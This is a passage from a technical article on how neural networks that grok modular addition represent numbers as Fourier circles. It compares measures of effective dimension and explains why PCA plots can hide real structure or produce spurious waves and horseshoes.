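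One frequency would be enough in principle, since the cosine in step 3 reaches 1 only when *c* is the right answer, but the lead over some wrong answers would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, which rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.962 at frequency 35, but only −0.65 at frequency 52.

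With equal weights on the five frequencies that the network uses, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Evidence for ten directions

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix. The transform treats each column as a function of the input number and splits it into waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies for 113 numbers, only six had a notable size in the embeddings. The later layers made significant use of just five, which they call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A plot of the embeddings can therefore show a circle that matters little to the solution.

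The same five key frequencies appear at the network's output. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, almost completely reproduce the matrix that converts the activations of the 512 MLP neurons into 113 scores. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm (its overall size).

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network depends on these directions. Its test loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the ten directions of the MLP activations halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. In a separate test on the final scores, removing the non-key frequencies, about 95% of the total, cut the loss by 70%, so those frequencies contributed only noise.

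These tests changed the later layers but not the embedding matrix. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) tested the embedding matrix of a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates a single state vector. This network also learned to add modulo 113, with six main frequencies. It needed 12 components of the embedding matrix, two per frequency, to reach 100% accuracy. When Rangamani removed the main components from the weight matrices, accuracy fell to 0.885%, or one in 113.

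Other runs, which used 30 to 70% of the table for training, had six to eight frequencies and always twice as many components as frequencies.

Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output layer one after another:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.885% |

Removing any one of the six circles lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, but with only one circle left, the network got just 6.2% of the answers right. A clean circle in a PCA plot can therefore be a part of the solution that produces few correct answers on its own.

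### From circles to effective dimension

Suppose an embedding matrix consists of *K* circles with the same radius *R*, each with a different frequency and in its own plane at right angles to the others. The two coordinates for frequency *k* are *R*cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and *R*sin(2π*ka*/*p*). Over all *p* numbers, each coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of *R*²/2, and the product of any two different coordinates averages to 0. The covariance matrix therefore has 2*K* equal eigenvalues, and each explained-variance ratio is 1/(2*K*). The entropy is

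*S* = −2*K* × (1/(2*K*)) × log(1/(2*K*)) = log(2*K*)

so the effective dimension, *e*^*S*, is 2*K*.

Five equal circles therefore have an effective dimension of 10. The effective dimension is lower when the circles are unequal. For example, it is 8 if one circle holds half of the variance and the other four hold an eighth each. A two-dimensional plot can properly show only one of these circles, which holds 20% of the variance if all five are equal. PCA may also mix several circles in one plot.

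For odd *p*, the upper limit is (*p* − 1)/2 circles, as in the ring with 26 frequencies for 53 symbols:

| Embeddings | Effective dimension, *p* = 53 | Effective dimension, *p* = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| One circle | 2 | 2 |
| Five equal circles | 10 | 10 |
| Equal circles at every frequency | 52 | 112 |
| Random numbers | about 47 (in 256 dimensions) | about 72 (in 128 dimensions) |

A full set of circles is perfectly structured but has a higher effective dimension than random noise. If training turned random embeddings into such a set, their effective dimension would rise as the structure formed.

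### Networks that use every frequency

For some simple networks, the full set gives the largest possible margin. The margin is the smallest gap, across all sums, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Researchers compare margins at a fixed overall weight size, because larger weights would widen every gap.

Using more frequencies can widen the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best-scoring wrong one. At frequency *k*, an answer that is wrong by *d* scores 1 − cos(2π*kd*/*p*) less than the right one. Averaged over all wrong answers, this gap is *p*/(*p* − 1) at every frequency, or 1.019 for *p* = 53. If the weights on the frequencies add up to 1, the total gap has the same average, so the smallest total gap can't exceed it. Equal weights on all 26 frequencies reach this limit because they give every wrong answer the same score.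 A single frequency gives a smallest gap of 0.007. The five key frequencies of the modulo-113 transformer, equally weighted, give about 0.48, where the maximum is 1.009.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights for a solution of this kind. The network is a two-layer MLP with one-hot inputs, whose hidden neurons square their input. Each neuron has one frequency, two random input phases, and an output phase equal to their sum. Across all frequencies, the useful terms add up at the right answer and cancel at every other, while the unwanted terms keep random phases and roughly cancel everywhere.

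The networks Gromov trained by gradient descent grokked and reached nearly the same weights. Extra neurons added copies of the existing frequencies with different phases, which improved the cancellation but added no new features.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that for the same type of network with at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden neurons, every solution with the largest possible margin uses every frequency, with one frequency per neuron. The networks they trained with a matching penalty on the weights approached this margin and contained all the frequencies. The theorem doesn't require the circles in the input weights to be equally large, so the effective dimension of these weights could still be somewhat below the maximum. The paper also describes weights that give the correct answer to every sum without concentrating on particular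 frequencies, but these have a smaller margin.

Similar results hold for related tasks. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a network with 1,024 hidden neurons learned a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, with nearly equal numbers of neurons settling on each frequency. However, that network trained on the whole table, so there were no unseen sums to test it on.

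Gromov's networks are the stronger evidence because they did generalise to unseen sums. Their input weights, which act as embeddings, had a clear structure that a test for low dimension could easily miss. Gromov instead measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on a single frequency. This measure is high whether the network as a whole uses five frequencies or all of them.

### What determines the number of circles

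A separate embedding matrix can greatly reduce the number of frequencies a network learns. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer on moduli from 59 to 66. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned all of the roughly 30 available frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding matrix or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, though McCracken and colleagues write that they don't know why.

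They do explain why a handful is enough. If a network picks its frequencies at random, each additional frequency makes it less likely that some wrong answer scores well on all of them. Their approximate calculation gives even odds of a margin of about 0.16 per frequency once the number of frequencies exceeds the natural logarithm of *p*. That logarithm is 4.0 for *p* = 53 and 4.7 for *p* = 113, close to the number of frequencies trained transformers use. The close match depends on the choice of constants, so how the number grows with *p* is a better test. In their experiments, with moduli up to 4,999, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

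By the same formula, a network adding modulo 4,999 would need eight or nine circles, or about 17 of the 4,998 possible directions. With a small modulus, the share is much larger. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks adding modulo 31 needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 available frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy. With a different learning rule, DFC, they needed 9.3.

The table below gives the number of frequencies in several trained networks. The number of directions is twice that, and the maximum is *p* − 1:

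| Network | *p* | Frequencies | Directions | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, five runs (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 112 |
| One-layer transformer, five runs (Nanda and colleagues) | 53 | 3–4 | 6–8 | 52 |
| Recurrent network (Rangamani) | 113 | 6–8 | 12–16 | 112 |
| Network trained by backpropagation (*Grokking Can Be Steered*) | 31 | 6.7 | about 13 | 30 |
| Network trained by DFC (*Grokking Can Be Steered*) | 31 | 9.3 | about 19 | 30 |
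| MLP with one-hot inputs (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | 35 | 70 | 70 |

The effect of weight decay is less clear. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a theory of two-layer networks in which weight decay sets a threshold that a frequency must cross to survive, and the random initial weights help determine which frequencies do. This suggests that stronger weight decay should leave fewer circles.

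Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found instead that dimensionality grew after grokking in three two-layer transformers that add modulo 53. The method looks for directions in the hidden activations that both vary a lot and strongly affect the output, then tests them by removing them. Shortly after grokking, about 15 directions met this standard. As training continued with weight decay, the number grew to about 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, both numbers stayed low. In the long runs, the number of directions sufficient for good performance barely changed, but the number that had to be removed before performance dropped to chance increased, so the network was storing more and more redundant copies of the solution.

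Schiffman attributes this to weight decay, which penalises the square of each weight and so penalises many small contributions less than a few large ones. For example, one contribution of size 1 has a penalty of 1, but four contributions of size ¼ add up to the same total with a penalty of 4 × 1/16 = ¼. If each frequency has its own weights, using all the frequencies gives the smallest penalty for a given margin. The calculation includes only the gap between the right answer and its immediate neighbour, so it favours high frequencies more than a full calculation would.

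It's unclear how far this applies to embeddings. Hidden activations can contain frequencies that the embeddings lack, since squaring a wave of frequency *k* produces one of frequency 2*k*. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the two-layer transformers of Nanda and colleagues, which had only three to five key frequencies despite weight decay. But the two results are not directly comparable, because those networks added modulo 113 and Nanda and colleagues counted frequencies in the output weights. Measuring the embedding matrix throughout a run as long as Schiffman's would show whether the embeddings spread out too.

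Replacing weight decay with dropout can also produce embeddings that spread over many frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained six such networks that reached at least about 99.6% test accuracy, with five to nine key frequencies each. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the embeddings were distributed over the frequencies. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when one dominates. The coefficient was 0.19 to 0.26 for the dropout networks, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for those with weight decay. A low value could mean many circles, or a few circles with a lot of noise. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training and that dropout forces a network to store its solution redundantly.

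## What do effective dimension and explained-variance entropy measure?

For embeddings that consist only of equal circles, the effective dimension is twice the number of circles. Trained embeddings also have a background of small irregularities, which makes the result depend heavily on the formula. The same matrix can have a "dimension" of 3, 4, 10, 41 or 44, and papers on grokking use several of these formulas under similar names.

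### One spectrum, many dimensions

Suppose that a circle holds 70% of the variance of 53 embeddings, 35% in each of its two directions, and that the other 50 directions hold 0.6% each. Write *s*₁, *s*₂, … for these explained-variance ratios, largest first. With natural logarithms, the explained-variance entropy is

*S* = −Σ *s*ᵢ log *s*ᵢ = 2 × 0.367 + 50 × 0.0307 = 2.27

and the effective dimension is *e*^2.27, or 9.7. Other common measures give very different numbers for the same list:

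| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with any variance | number of *s*ᵢ above 0 | 52 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | smallest *k* with *s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ ≥ 0.95 | 44 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | the same with 0.90 | 36 |
| Effective dimension | *e*^*S* | 9.7 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ² | 4.1 |
| Stable rank | 1 / *s*₁ | 2.9 |

The last three can be interpreted by picking one of the 52 directions at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance. Two independent picks agree with probability Σ *s*ᵢ² = 0.247, as they would with 4.1 equally likely directions. Always guessing the direction with the largest share is right 35% of the time, as it would be with 2.9 equally likely directions. The entropy describes a long series of picks. Nearly all the probability falls on about 9.7^*R* of the 52^*R* possible series of *R* picks. Roy and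 Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* uses a 1960 theorem by Campbell to interpret the exponential of an entropy similarly, as the average number of significant dimensions per vector when many vectors are approximated together.

These three measures belong to one family, as Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, explains. The Rényi entropy of order *q* is

*H*_*q* = log(Σ *s*ᵢ^*q*) / (1 − *q*)

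and its exponential is a dimension. It approaches the effective dimension as *q* approaches 1, equals the participation ratio at *q* = 2, and approaches the stable rank as *q* grows without limit. At *q* = 0 it counts every direction with any variance. Higher orders give more weight to the large components. In the example, the 50 small directions contribute 68% of the entropy but less than 1% of Σ *s*ᵢ².

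The effective dimension is therefore never smaller than the participation ratio, which is never smaller than the stable rank. They are equal only when all the directions in use hold the same variance, so reporting two of them gives more information about how evenly the variance is spread than reporting one. If both are 10, the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, as with five equal circles. Values such as 9.7 and 4.1 mean that a few directions each hold a lot of variance and many others each hold a little.

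The gap is just as wide in ordinary data. Del Giudice analysed 30 personality scores from 617,180 people and got an entropy-based effective dimension of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8, and an estimate of 4.4 from the largest component alone. Del Giudice recommends the entropy-based measure for general use and considers the largest-component estimate too insensitive for most purposes.

### The same name for different numbers

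Roy and Vetterli's own effective rank is also the exponential of an entropy, but they compute it from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances if the data are centred. The singular values are therefore more even than the variances. In the example, a large direction has 58 times the variance of a small one but only 7.6 times the singular value, so the effective rank is 40.6, more than four times the effective dimension. Roy and Vetterli also don't centre the matrix, so an offset shared by all the embeddings would count as an extra component.

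Grokking papers differ in similar ways. The "effective dimension" of Liu and colleagues is the entropy version, but in *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026), "effective dimensionality" is the participation ratio of hidden activations. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) also study hidden activations, but use normalised spectral entropy, *S* / log *d*, where *d* is the number of neurons in the layer. They point out that DeMoss and colleagues had used "spectral entropy" to mean the entropy of the singular values of weight matrices.

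Dividing by log *d* puts every result between 0 and 1 but doesn't make layers of different widths comparable. A value of 0.61 corresponds to an effective dimension of 19 in a layer of 128 neurons and 29 in a layer of 256. The divisor matters even more for embeddings, because the entropy of 53 centred points can't exceed log 52. When divided by log 256, no set of 53 embeddings can score above 0.71, and the example scores 0.41. When divided by log 52, the example scores 0.57.

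Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, define another effective dimension, for the matrix that turns a transformer's final activations into scores. It equals 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the matrix's squared singular values in direction *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of the activations' squared length in that direction. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are equal in every direction, this is the participation ratio. They compared their measure with the number of components that hold 95% of the activations' variance. Across 12 small tasks, the typical difference was 2.7 at the end of training in networks that had grokked, and 24.9 while networks were still memorising, when the 95% count was always higher. One would expect a long tail of small components to produce a gap in this direction, since in the worked example the 95% count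 is 44 and the effective dimension is 4.1.

### The formula affects when the dimension falls

Suppose that a circle grows out of an even background during training. All the measures go down, but at different times:

| Share of variance in the circle | Effective dimension | Participation ratio | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (all 52 directions equal) | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| 36% | 30 | 14 | 49 |
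| 70% | 9.7 | 4.1 | 44 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2 |

Kazanskii dates the collapse of a layer's dimension to the first step when it drops below half its initial value. Under that rule, the participation ratio would collapse when the circle reached 23% of the variance, the effective dimension at 41% and the 95% count at about 91%. A single run could cross these thresholds thousands of steps apart. Researchers using different measures can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the dimension falls before or after generalisation, even if their networks behave identically.

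### What random embeddings score

The effective dimension of about 47 for random embeddings follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how unevenly chance spreads the variance. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, derives the law for large matrices of independent Gaussian numbers and notes that centring the data uses up one observation. For 53 embeddings in 256 dimensions, this leaves 52 variances, whose spread depends on the ratio *q* = 52/256 = 0.203. Scaled to an average of 1, they follow the density

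ρ(*x*) = √[(*x*₊ − *x*)(*x* − *x*₋)] / (2π*qx*)

between *x*₋ = (1 − √*q*)² = 0.30 and *x*₊ = (1 + √*q*)² = 2.10. The largest variance is about seven times the smallest, although the process that generated the numbers favours no direction.

The participation ratio requires only the average of *x*². By Rice's formula this is 1 + *q* + 1/256 = 1.207, where the last term corrects for the matrix being finite. Each explained-variance ratio is *x*/52, so

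participation ratio ≈ 52 / 1.207 ≈ 43

For the entropy, substituting *x*/52 into the definition gives

*S* = log 52 − (average of *x* log *x*)

Near *x* = 1, *x* log *x* is approximately (*x* − 1) + (*x* − 1)²/2. The first term averages to 0. The second averages to *q*/2, because the average of (*x* − 1)² is *q*, and the averages of the later terms cancel. Therefore *S* ≈ log 52 − 52/512 = 3.85, and the effective dimension is about 47.

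In quantum mechanics, *Average Entropy of a Subsystem* derives this formula for a small part of a system in a random state, using complex numbers. *Entanglement in random pure states* (Kumar and Pandey, 2011) also covers matrices of real numbers, such as embeddings. The Marchenko–Pastur law has the same form for real and complex matrices.

The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Random embeddings | Maximum | Effective dimension | Participation ratio |
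|---|---|---|---|
| 53 in 64 dimensions | 52 | 35 | 28 |
| 53 in 256 dimensions | 52 | 47 | 43 |
| 97 in 128 dimensions | 96 | 66 | 55 |
| 113 in 128 dimensions | 112 | 72 | 59 |

A network with narrower embeddings has a lower effective dimension even before training. An effective dimension of 35 for 53 embeddings would therefore be a sign of considerable structure if the embeddings had 256 dimensions, but pure noise gives the same value in 64 dimensions.

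### Bias from small samples

The Gaussian process behind these random embeddings varies equally in all 256 dimensions, yet 53 samples from it have a participation ratio of 43. Del Giudice explains that the variances measured in a sample are more spread out than those of its population, so these measures tend to be too low. The bias is severe when the number of variables is close to or greater than the number of observations.

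Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found a simple approximation for the participation ratio. For *P* inputs and *Q* neurons,

1/measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true

on average, provided that all three numbers are large and the rows and columns have similar lengths. With 200 inputs, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, the measured value would be about 29.

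Chun and colleagues also correct the bias. The participation ratio is a ratio of two averages, each of products of four matrix entries. Products that repeat an input or neuron more often than the definition requires distort both averages, so the corrected version omits them. In simulations with a true value of 50, this version came close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They then applied it to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected dimension was much too low in every layer, though it rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. Nearly all of the correction came from accounting for the missing sentences, because the activations already included every neuron.

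Whether to apply such a correction to embeddings depends on whether the question is about the data at hand or the population behind them, a distinction Del Giudice draws. The embedding matrix of a network that adds modulo 53 covers every symbol the network will receive, so there is no larger population to estimate, and the uncorrected number describes the matrix accurately. For random embeddings, the correction would also be unstable. The measured 1/43 is almost exactly 1/52 + 1/256, which leaves the reciprocal of the true dimension close to zero, so a small change in the measurement would greatly change the estimate. Comparing the uncorrected number with the random baseline makes more sense.

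For hidden activations, however, a researcher may use only some of the pairs of numbers. By the same approximation, a true participation ratio of 50 would appear as about 33 on 100 pairs and 49 on all 2,809. A difference in the measured ratio between the training and test sets could therefore come entirely from their sizes.

### What the variances leave out

All of these measures discard the directions and the positions of the symbols, so they can't detect whether the symbols on a circle are scrambled. Different shapes can also have the same effective dimension. A cigar-shaped cloud with 77.3% of its variance along its length and 11.35% in each of the other two directions has an effective dimension of 2.0, the same as a perfect circle. The cloud's participation ratio is 1.6 and the circle's is 2, so calculating both measures would distinguish these two cases.

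The measures also do not account for curvature. Del Giudice stresses that effective dimension is not an approximation to intrinsic dimension and can be larger than it (as in the ring with 26 frequencies), smaller or equal. Dimension estimates based on distances between nearest neighbours are designed for curved shapes.

The function a network computes does not determine the effective dimension of its embeddings. If an MLP's first layer multiplies each embedding by a weight matrix, making one direction of the embeddings ten times smaller and the matching weights ten times larger leaves every output the same. Rescaling directions like this could raise the effective dimension in the worked example from 9.7 to 52, or lower it almost to 2. The initial weights and weight decay help determine which of these equivalent versions training produces. Effective dimension can therefore fall without any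 change in what the network has learned.

A direction with little variance can be important. If a direction holds 1% of the variance and the next layer multiplies the values along it by 10, its variance grows by a factor of 100 and equals the total variance of the original embeddings.

### When truncating the weights destroys the solution

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, tested how much networks depend on the smaller components of their weights. Xu trained transformers to compute *x* + *y*, *xy* and *x*² + *y*² modulo 97, with three network sizes and five levels of weight decay. All 15 combinations grokked.

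Xu first analysed the path that the weights took during training by flattening each saved checkpoint into a vector and subtracting the initial weights. A decomposition similar to PCA then gave the path's main directions. Keeping two to six of these directions was enough to preserve 95% of each network's original accuracy.

Xu then kept only the largest singular components of the total change in each weight matrix during training. With 50 components per matrix, about 88% of the squared size of the changes remained, but accuracy was at chance, about 1%. Accuracy began to recover only at around 80 to 100 components. With 64 components, the smallest network had a mean accuracy of 67% at the lowest weight decay and 3.5% at the highest.

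Xu concludes that the share of squared size is not a reliable guide to what a network needs. The path analysis also supports this, because its first three directions held over 96% of the path's variance in every case but for one network gave a mean accuracy of only 57%.

A low-dimensional path does not require low-dimensional matrices, because a straight line connects the initial weights to any final weights. Each direction of the path is itself a vector with hundreds of thousands of entries.

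The truncation result has another possible explanation. Xu truncated all the transformer's matrices at once (12 in the smallest network), so moderate errors in each could add up to a complete failure. A useful control would be to add random noise to the full matrices, equal in size to the truncation error. If the networks still worked with the noise but not after truncation, the discarded components would have to contain something specific that the solution needs.

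Xu also left the embeddings and output layers at their trained values, so the experiment doesn't show that embeddings depend on small components. In Rangamani's recurrent network, which learned only addition, the embeddings didn't depend on small components.

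## When can a PCA plot be trusted?

Unlike effective dimension, a PCA plot shows where each symbol lies along two of the principal components, so it can reveal a circle and the order of the numbers around it. But a plot can fail to show a circle that exists, and PCA can produce waves and arches from data that contain neither.

### Two equal circles can hide each other

Suppose that a network adds modulo 8 and places each number on two circles of radius 1, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 2. Each embedding then has four coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the first circle and *x*₃ and *x*₄ for the second:

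| Number | First circle (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Second circle (*x*₃, *x*₄) | Plot A: *x*₁ and *x*₃ | Plot B: (*x*₁ + *x*₃)/√2 and (*x*₂ + *x*₄)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0) | (0.50, 1.21) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | (−0.71, 0) | (−0.50, −0.21) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
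| 5 | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0) | (−0.50, 0.21) |
| 6 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 7 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | (0.71, 0) | (0.50, −1.21) |

Each coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and no two are correlated, so all four eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal, and any two perpendicular directions can be the first two principal components. Plots A and B are both correct PCA plots of these embeddings. In plot A, the eight numbers fall on five points of a parabola. In plot B, 4 is at the centre and 0 is the farthest out. Neither plot looks like a circle, although the embeddings consist of two perfect circles.

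In a trained network the eigenvalues are never exactly equal, but near-equality causes the same problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a small change to a matrix can rotate its eigenvectors. The sine of the angle is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between the eigenvalues. If one circle has a variance of 0.52 in each direction and the other 0.50, irregularities of size 0.01 could tilt the plane of the plot by up to 30°. In the attention weights of all 12 grokking runs, Xu found that the two largest singular values came within 0.002 to 0.02 of each other before generalisation, which left the leading directions free to rotate.

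Mixing may also explain a result that seems to contradict the 2022 claim. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained MLPs without embeddings on addition modulo 53 and applied PCA to the weights of the last layer. Networks with two layers of weights grokked, but their PCA plots showed no circle. Networks with a third layer also grokked, but circles appeared only for some activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers).

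Salah and Yevick suggest that the two-layer networks were not nonlinear enough to produce a circle. Alternatively, PCA may have mixed 26 circles, since such networks can use every available frequency at similar strength, as both Gromov and Morwani's team found. McCracken and colleagues found that a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, which would make separate circles easier to see. Salah and Yevick's Fourier analysis supports the mixing explanation, since the weights attached to some hidden neurons were close to pure waves. However, the weights attached to others had no clear period, so mixing may not fully explain the missing circle.

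### How faint a circle PCA can find

A single circle can also disappear in noise. Suppose that 53 embeddings have random noise of variance 1 in each of 256 dimensions, and that a circle adds an extra variance θ in each of two directions. For large matrices, random matrix theory gives a sharp limit, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. The leading components carry information about the circle only if

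θ > √(*d*/*n*) = √(256/52) ≈ 2.2

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of points, less one for centring. Below the threshold, the largest chance fluctuations in the noise outweigh the circle. Above it, the squared correlation between the true coordinates on the circle and the plotted ones is (θ² − *d*/*n*) / (θ(θ + 1)), after rotating the plot to match:

| Extra variance θ | Circle's share of all variance | Correlation with the plotted coordinates |
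|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 7.2% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 13.5% | 0.97 |

A circle can meet the threshold with only a small share of the total variance because the noise is spread over 256 dimensions. With 7% of the variance, it would look like a ragged ring. Liu and colleagues' plot at 1,000 iterations shows no visible structure, which is some evidence against a single, moderately strong circle at that time, but not against a circle with 1% of the variance or several circles of similar strength.

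### Structure outside the first two components

The calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, but memorisation could create a few strong directions unrelated to addition. If two such directions each account for 10% of the variance, and a circle's two directions each account for 5%, the circle lies in the third and fourth components. The usual plot of the first two components then does not show it.

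A remedy is to plot more components. Salah and Yevick plotted successive pairs of components for a network with two hidden layers trained on addition modulo 20. The first two pairs showed five clusters of four numbers, and the third pair showed four clusters of five. A circle produces such clusters when its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. At frequency 4, for example, the numbers 0, 5, 10 and 15 all land on the same point, because adding 5 moves a number 5 × 4/20 = 1 full turn around the circle. These patterns appeared only some time after the network had grokked.

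Checking more plots also makes it more likely that one will look like a circle by chance. The 52 components of 53 embeddings form 26 successive pairs and 1,326 pairs in total, so a researcher who checks all 1,326 needs a stricter standard for what counts as a circle.

Even a complete set of principal components leaves out a lot, because PCA uses only the variances and correlations of the coordinates. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show that an ordinary cloud of points, a dataset with several clusters, and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components.

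### Why PCA turns smooth data into waves

PCA can also produce structure that is easy to misinterpret. Suppose that the similarity of two embeddings, measured by their dot product after centring, depends only on the difference between their numbers:

Eᵢ · Eⱼ = *f*(*i* − *j*), with differences taken modulo *p*

The coordinates in a PCA plot are eigenvectors of the table of these dot products, up to scale. To find them, multiply the table by a wave of frequency *k*. With *m* = *i* − *j*,

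Σⱼ *f*(*i* − *j*) e^(2πi*kj*/*p*) = e^(2πi*ki*/*p*) × Σₘ *f*(*m*) e^(−2πi*km*/*p*)

In the exponents, the i after 2π is the imaginary unit. The result is the same wave times a constant, so every wave is an eigenvector whatever *f* is. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have the same eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

For example, suppose that before centring, each of 53 numbers has a similarity of 1 with itself, ½ with each of its two neighbours and 0 with all others. The eigenvalue for frequency *k* is 1 + cos(2π*k*/53), which is largest at *k* = 1. The PCA plot shows a perfect circle with the numbers in order, although that circle accounts for only 7.8% of the variance. The numbers form a ring, since each resembles its neighbours, but the embeddings have no special plane in which a network does its arithmetic. The plot shows only the lowest of 26 frequencies,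 and the next-lowest is almost as strong.

Physicists see the same effect in lattices, which are regular grids of particles or magnetic spins. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that when shifting the whole grid makes no difference to the system, the PCA eigenvalues come from a Fourier transform of the sampled configurations. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) takes a list of 50 random values, each repeated five times, and makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. PCA of the copies gives sine and cosine waves, although the original list was random.

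### Horseshoes, gene maps and phantom oscillations

If the items lie along a line instead of a ring, the first component is typically close to half a wave along the line, cos *t*, and the second is close to a full wave, cos 2*t*. Plotting one against the other gives roughly a parabola, because cos 2*t* = 2cos² *t* − 1. Statisticians call this arch a horseshoe.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed data on 401 members of the US House of Representatives and 669 votes from 2005. They measured the distance *d* between two members as roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed, then converted it to 1 − e^(−*d*), which reduces the influence of large distances. They mapped the members with multidimensional scaling, a method closely related to PCA. The members formed "twin horseshoes", one for each party, and PCA of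 the votes gave a similar picture.

Their explanation needs only one political dimension. In their model, members sit at even intervals on a line from left to right, and each bill divides the line at a random point. Two members disagree when the dividing point falls between them, so the frequency of disagreement equals their distance on the line. The method would recover a straight line from these exact distances, but the converted distances produce a curve. After conversion, a member at one end is 0.39 from the middle and 0.63 from the other end, whereas a straight line would require 0.78. The order of members along the curve matches their order from left to right, but the curve's second dimension does not represent a second political issue.

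Plot A contains the same parabola, but it comes from two mixed circles. The labels distinguish the two cases, because they run once from end to end along a horseshoe but run from 0 to 4 and then back along the same points in plot A.

A similar mistake affected the study of human migration. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted gradients in PCA maps of European genes as traces of ancient population expansions. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that similar gradients arise without any expansion, in models where populations exchange genes mainly with their neighbours and have reached equilibrium. François and colleagues later simulated farmers spreading across Europe and found that the gradients often ran perpendicular to the expansion. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component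 Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built a version of PCA that corrects for the similarity of neighbouring populations.

In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) named these patterns "phantom oscillations". As Dyer and Kording explain, Shinn applied PCA to signals that varied smoothly in time or space, and to brief signals shifted relative to one another, and obtained oscillating components in both cases. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) contains a small calculation that shows how shifts do this. Suppose that many neurons all follow one bell-shaped signal *z*(*t*), with neuron *n* scaling it by *a*ₙ. The data then have only one dimension. If neuron *n* responds earlier by a small time τₙ, its activity becomes

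*a*ₙ*z*(*t* + τₙ) ≈ *a*ₙ*z*(*t*) + *a*ₙτₙ*z*′(*t*)

The second term adds a component shaped like the slope of the bell, which rises and then falls below zero. Larger shifts add higher derivatives, each with more oscillations than the last, even though no neuron oscillates.

### The path of a random walk

Researchers also use PCA to plot how a network's weights move during training, with each saved checkpoint as one point. The checkpoints are ordered in time, and successive ones are close together, so we should expect waves in the plot.

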